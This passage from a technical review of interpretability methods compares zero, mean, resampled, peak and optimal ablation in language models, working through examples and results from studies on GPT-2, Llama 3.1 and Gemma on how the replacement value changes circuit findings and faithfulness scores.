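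Suppose also that the model's output equals this activation, and measure loss by the squared change in output. Averaged over the four texts, the loss is 7 for zero, 6 for resampling, 4 for the peak and 3 for the mean. The mean is the optimal constant only because the output is linear in the activation. If the model instead squares the activation, the output is 1 on three texts and 25 on the fourth. The average output is then 7, so the optimal constant is √7, or about 2.65.

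Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage that a replacement can do. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the text. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the text as a different one or enters a state it never reached in training. Every constant deletes the same information, so if one constant causes more loss than another, the extra loss must come from spoofing. In the linear example, at least 4 of the 7 units of loss under zero ablation come from spoofing.

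### Two comparisons from 2024

Li and Janson measured the spoofing effect in GPT-2-small on indirect object identification, a task in which one of two people named in a sentence gives something away and the model must name the recipient. They ablated each attention head and MLP block separately. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. This suggests that about nine tenths of a typical component's measured importance under zero ablation was damage caused by the zero itself.

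Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss, so its loss can't be higher than that of the other three methods, and only the size of the gap is informative. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces the names in the sentence with random ones. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both resampling and the mean, and 0.59 for zero. Zero ablation therefore changed the order of the components as well as inflating their scores.

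Pochinkov and colleagues found much smaller differences between constants. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in attention layers and measured how often the model still predicted the right token, which is the next token for Mistral 7B and a hidden token for RoBERTa.

| Replacement | Mistral, 50% ablated | Mistral, 90% ablated | RoBERTa, 50% ablated | RoBERTa, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
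| Peak | 51.3% | 11.7% | 52.6% | 6.4% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 10.8% | 51.1% | 10.5% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% | 48.7% | 11.2% |
| Resampled from random tokens | 26.1% | 7.4% | 24.8% | 7.6% |

The intact models scored 60.1% and 73.0%. Peak ablation did best in three of the four columns, but zero did best in the fourth. In a vision transformer, the three constants didn't differ significantly. We would expect this if most of the neurons are centred on zero, because their mean and peak would then be close to zero. Resampling scored low partly because it used strings of random tokens, which produce activations unlike those from ordinary language.

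The study also counts the least harmful value as the best. That is a reasonable standard for shrinking a model, but it doesn't establish that a neuron's most common value means "nothing detected", because if a neuron is active on most texts, its most common value is an active one.

### Circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues used both zero and mean values as baselines for gated neurons when looking for circuits, small parts of a model that account for a particular behaviour. They built these circuits from activations in the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, measured after the gate and before the block's outgoing weights. The main task was subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

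The neurons were scored in two settings. In the paired setting, each sentence had a partner with the subject switched between singular and plural, and a neuron's baseline was its activation on the partner. In the unpaired setting, the baseline was zero.

The scores come from integrated gradients and from RelP, a method that needs only one gradient. RelP treats the SiLU factor, the attention weights and the normalisation as constants, so the only nonlinear step left is the product of the gate and v. In a product u × v, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives u × v twice, so RelP halves the gradients there to make the attributions add up to u × v.

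To test a circuit, they replaced every neuron outside it with its mean and checked whether the preference for the right verb survived. Then they replaced the neurons inside it instead and checked whether the preference disappeared. With paired sentences, about 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Circuits made from the blocks' outputs instead of their inner neurons had to be about 100 times as large.

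Arora and colleagues repeated the unpaired tests with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. Inner neurons still gave smaller circuits than the other parts of the original model, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients.

So a zero baseline can find useful neurons even when zero isn't their resting value. But the experiment compared attribution methods and types of unit. It didn't compare zero and mean baselines for the same attributions.

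The replacement value also affects a circuit's score. Faithfulness, the main score, is calculated by subtracting the fully ablated model's performance from both the circuit's performance and the intact model's, then dividing the first result by the second. If the intact model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3, faithfulness is 75% when the fully ablated model scores 0, but 50% when it scores 2. Two studies that use different replacement values can therefore report different percentages for circuits that perform equally well.

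Setting a neuron's activation to zero raises it if its normal value is negative. Arora and colleagues studied one such neuron in a version of Llama 3.1. Its negative activations were linked to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They asked the model questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most of the 50 questions, they could make the model's top answer switch from the capital to the state.

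### A 57% effect that disappeared

A 2026 experiment shows that zero activation can be a misleading baseline for an individual attention head. It used Gemma-2-2B and a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, one of which responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The researcher ablated the heads in the same layer one at a time to find which one supplied this feature.

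Zero ablation suggested a simple circuit in which head 3 drove the feature, but mean ablation did not support this. Setting head 3's output to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, compared with 12% for head 6, the head that mattered most to the model's accuracy on the task. Replacing head 3's output with its mean instead raised the feature's activation by 7%, and no head reduced it substantially under mean ablation.

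Suppose, for example, that a feature is ReLU(s + t − 5), where s comes from the rest of the model and t comes from the head, which outputs 4 on every text. For a text with s = 8, the feature's activation is 7. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the activation to 3, a drop of 57%, while setting it to its mean of 4 changes nothing. The feature depends on the head's constant output, but that constant carries no information about repetition.

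The evidence comes from one model and one layer, and the researcher didn't try resampling. Mean ablation could also have missed a real contribution if other heads took over when head 3 lost its information. Another feature, for parallel or repeated phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods when the researcher ablated head 6, so the choice of method didn't change every result.

### How often the choice changes the result

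Recent evidence for zero activation is more reassuring when large groups of components are removed. Li and Subramani tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and science questions. They replaced the activations of whole circuits, once with zeros and once with means, and recorded the drop in accuracy. Across pairs of tasks, the drops from zeros and means had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the attribution method.

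They also measured how much more accuracy the model lost when they removed a circuit than when they removed a random set of the same size, as a share of its original accuracy. For neurons selected by RelP in the two Llama models, this fell from 0.48 and 0.49 with zeros to 0.39 and 0.36 with means. They always chose the circuits using altered inputs as the baseline and varied only the replacement values in the test, so the agreement doesn't extend to attributions computed from zero.

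In some tasks the replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. The model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time whether a set of its heads was ablated with zeros, with means or with values specific to each problem.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a larger effect when searching GPT-2-small for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. It scored each method by the chance that a true backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so random guessing scores 0.5. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with random values of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. Switching to the paper's own method, which considers heads in combination, helped far more than changing the replacement value, with scores between 0.941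 and 0.974 across all four.

The results of zero ablation can also be harder to interpret. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes it as harsher than mean ablation and found its results more variable. In one Llama model, keeping only one set of heads and zeroing the rest preserved accuracy well, yet removing that set did little damage. The paper attributes this either to zeroing, which can remove heads that interfere with the task, or to redundancy among the heads.

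*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of models trained for reasoning, chose zero ablation deliberately, describing it as an aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is completely off. It reported that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group from another. The larger differences under zero ablation are a weak reason to prefer it, because they could come from spoofing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead tested its circuits with mean ablation, but conceded that a stricter test with resampled values was much harder to pass.

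Results on *MIB* (2025), the main public benchmark for circuits, favour counterfactual values from matched inputs. The benchmark also includes means and optimal constants, the latter found by adjusting the mean step by step to lower the loss. Arora and colleagues reproduce its results for Llama 3.1 on five tasks. The score measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. The same attribution method scored 0.15 with means and 0.08 with counterfactual values, while random circuits scored 0.74. But the test replaces everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values, which gives attributions that use those values an advantage, as in Dhawan's fly model.

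Circuits found with two different replacement values may differ and still reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models. Even repeated searches under the same conditions produced different sets of connections, although the resulting circuits did the same job.

### Does the replacement define the task?

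Researchers disagree about what these differences mean. One view is that the replacement value helps determine what is being tested. In the task with the two names, a model has to predict that the next word is a name and then choose the right one. Zero ablation destroys the information needed for both steps, so a circuit has to contain both mechanisms to pass the test. Replacing activations with their mean over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

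A test on two tiny transformers supports this view. A compiler had produced their weights from known programs, so researchers knew what every part did. An earlier study had defined the correct circuits by zero ablation but searched for them with resampled values, and its algorithms did rather badly. When other researchers used resampling for both the definition and the search, and had the algorithms remove the same kind of connection that made up the circuits, all three algorithms found the circuits perfectly.

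The opposing view is that mean and resampled values both approximate the same quantity with little computation. Let x be the activations we keep, y the ones we replace, and f the output. The quantity is the average of f(x, y) over all the values y might take. Mean ablation computes f at the average y, and resampling computes f at a single random y. The neuron from before has an activation of 1 on three texts and 5 on the fourth. If the output is the square of that activation, the true average is 7, while mean ablation gives 4 and resampling gives either 1 or 25.

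The two approximations, mean ablation and resampling, can fail in different ways. When a model had to choose which of three sports a named athlete played, mean ablation reduced its accuracy to 33%, the rate for random guessing. Resampling reduced it to 0%, because activations from another athlete pushed the model towards that athlete's sport.

The second view explains why mean ablation and resampling disagree, but researchers still have to choose which question to ask, because they must decide which texts to average over. A mean over ordinary web text wouldn't indicate that a name comes next, so for the task with the two names it might work much like zero. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the dataset.

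### Silencing many units at once

Another objection applies to every replacement value. Researchers usually test a small circuit by ablating everything else, which can mean hundreds of thousands of neurons. With so many to choose from, a search can find a set of neurons whose ablation effects happen to cancel, and the small circuit that remains will seem to explain the behaviour.

Suppose the output is k + p − q, where p and q are both 5 on every text. A circuit that contains only k passes the test, because setting both p and q to zero, or both to their means, leaves the output unchanged. But setting only p to zero lowers the output by 5, so the model depends on p.

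Researchers who raise this objection propose ablating random subsets of the units outside the circuit, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. A circuit that relies on cancellation will then fail. An unrestricted adversary could also break a correct circuit by exploiting random noise. One solution is to make it use the same subset for a whole batch of texts. One of these researchers suspected that cancellation might affect recent work on neuron circuits, but hadn't checked.

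Optimal ablation may seem especially vulnerable, since it tunes its constants to make the remaining circuit perform well. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tests this by comparing random circuits with circuits found by a search. On the task with the two names, random circuits had a loss of 2.72 under optimal ablation, against 0.18 for the selected ones. Under mean ablation, the losses were 4.53 and 0.26. Tuning the constants improved the random circuits but didn't make them work, which is evidence that the constants don't create mechanisms by themselves. The comparison doesn't rule out cancellation in the selected circuits, because the random circuits hadn't gone through a search that could exploit cancellation.
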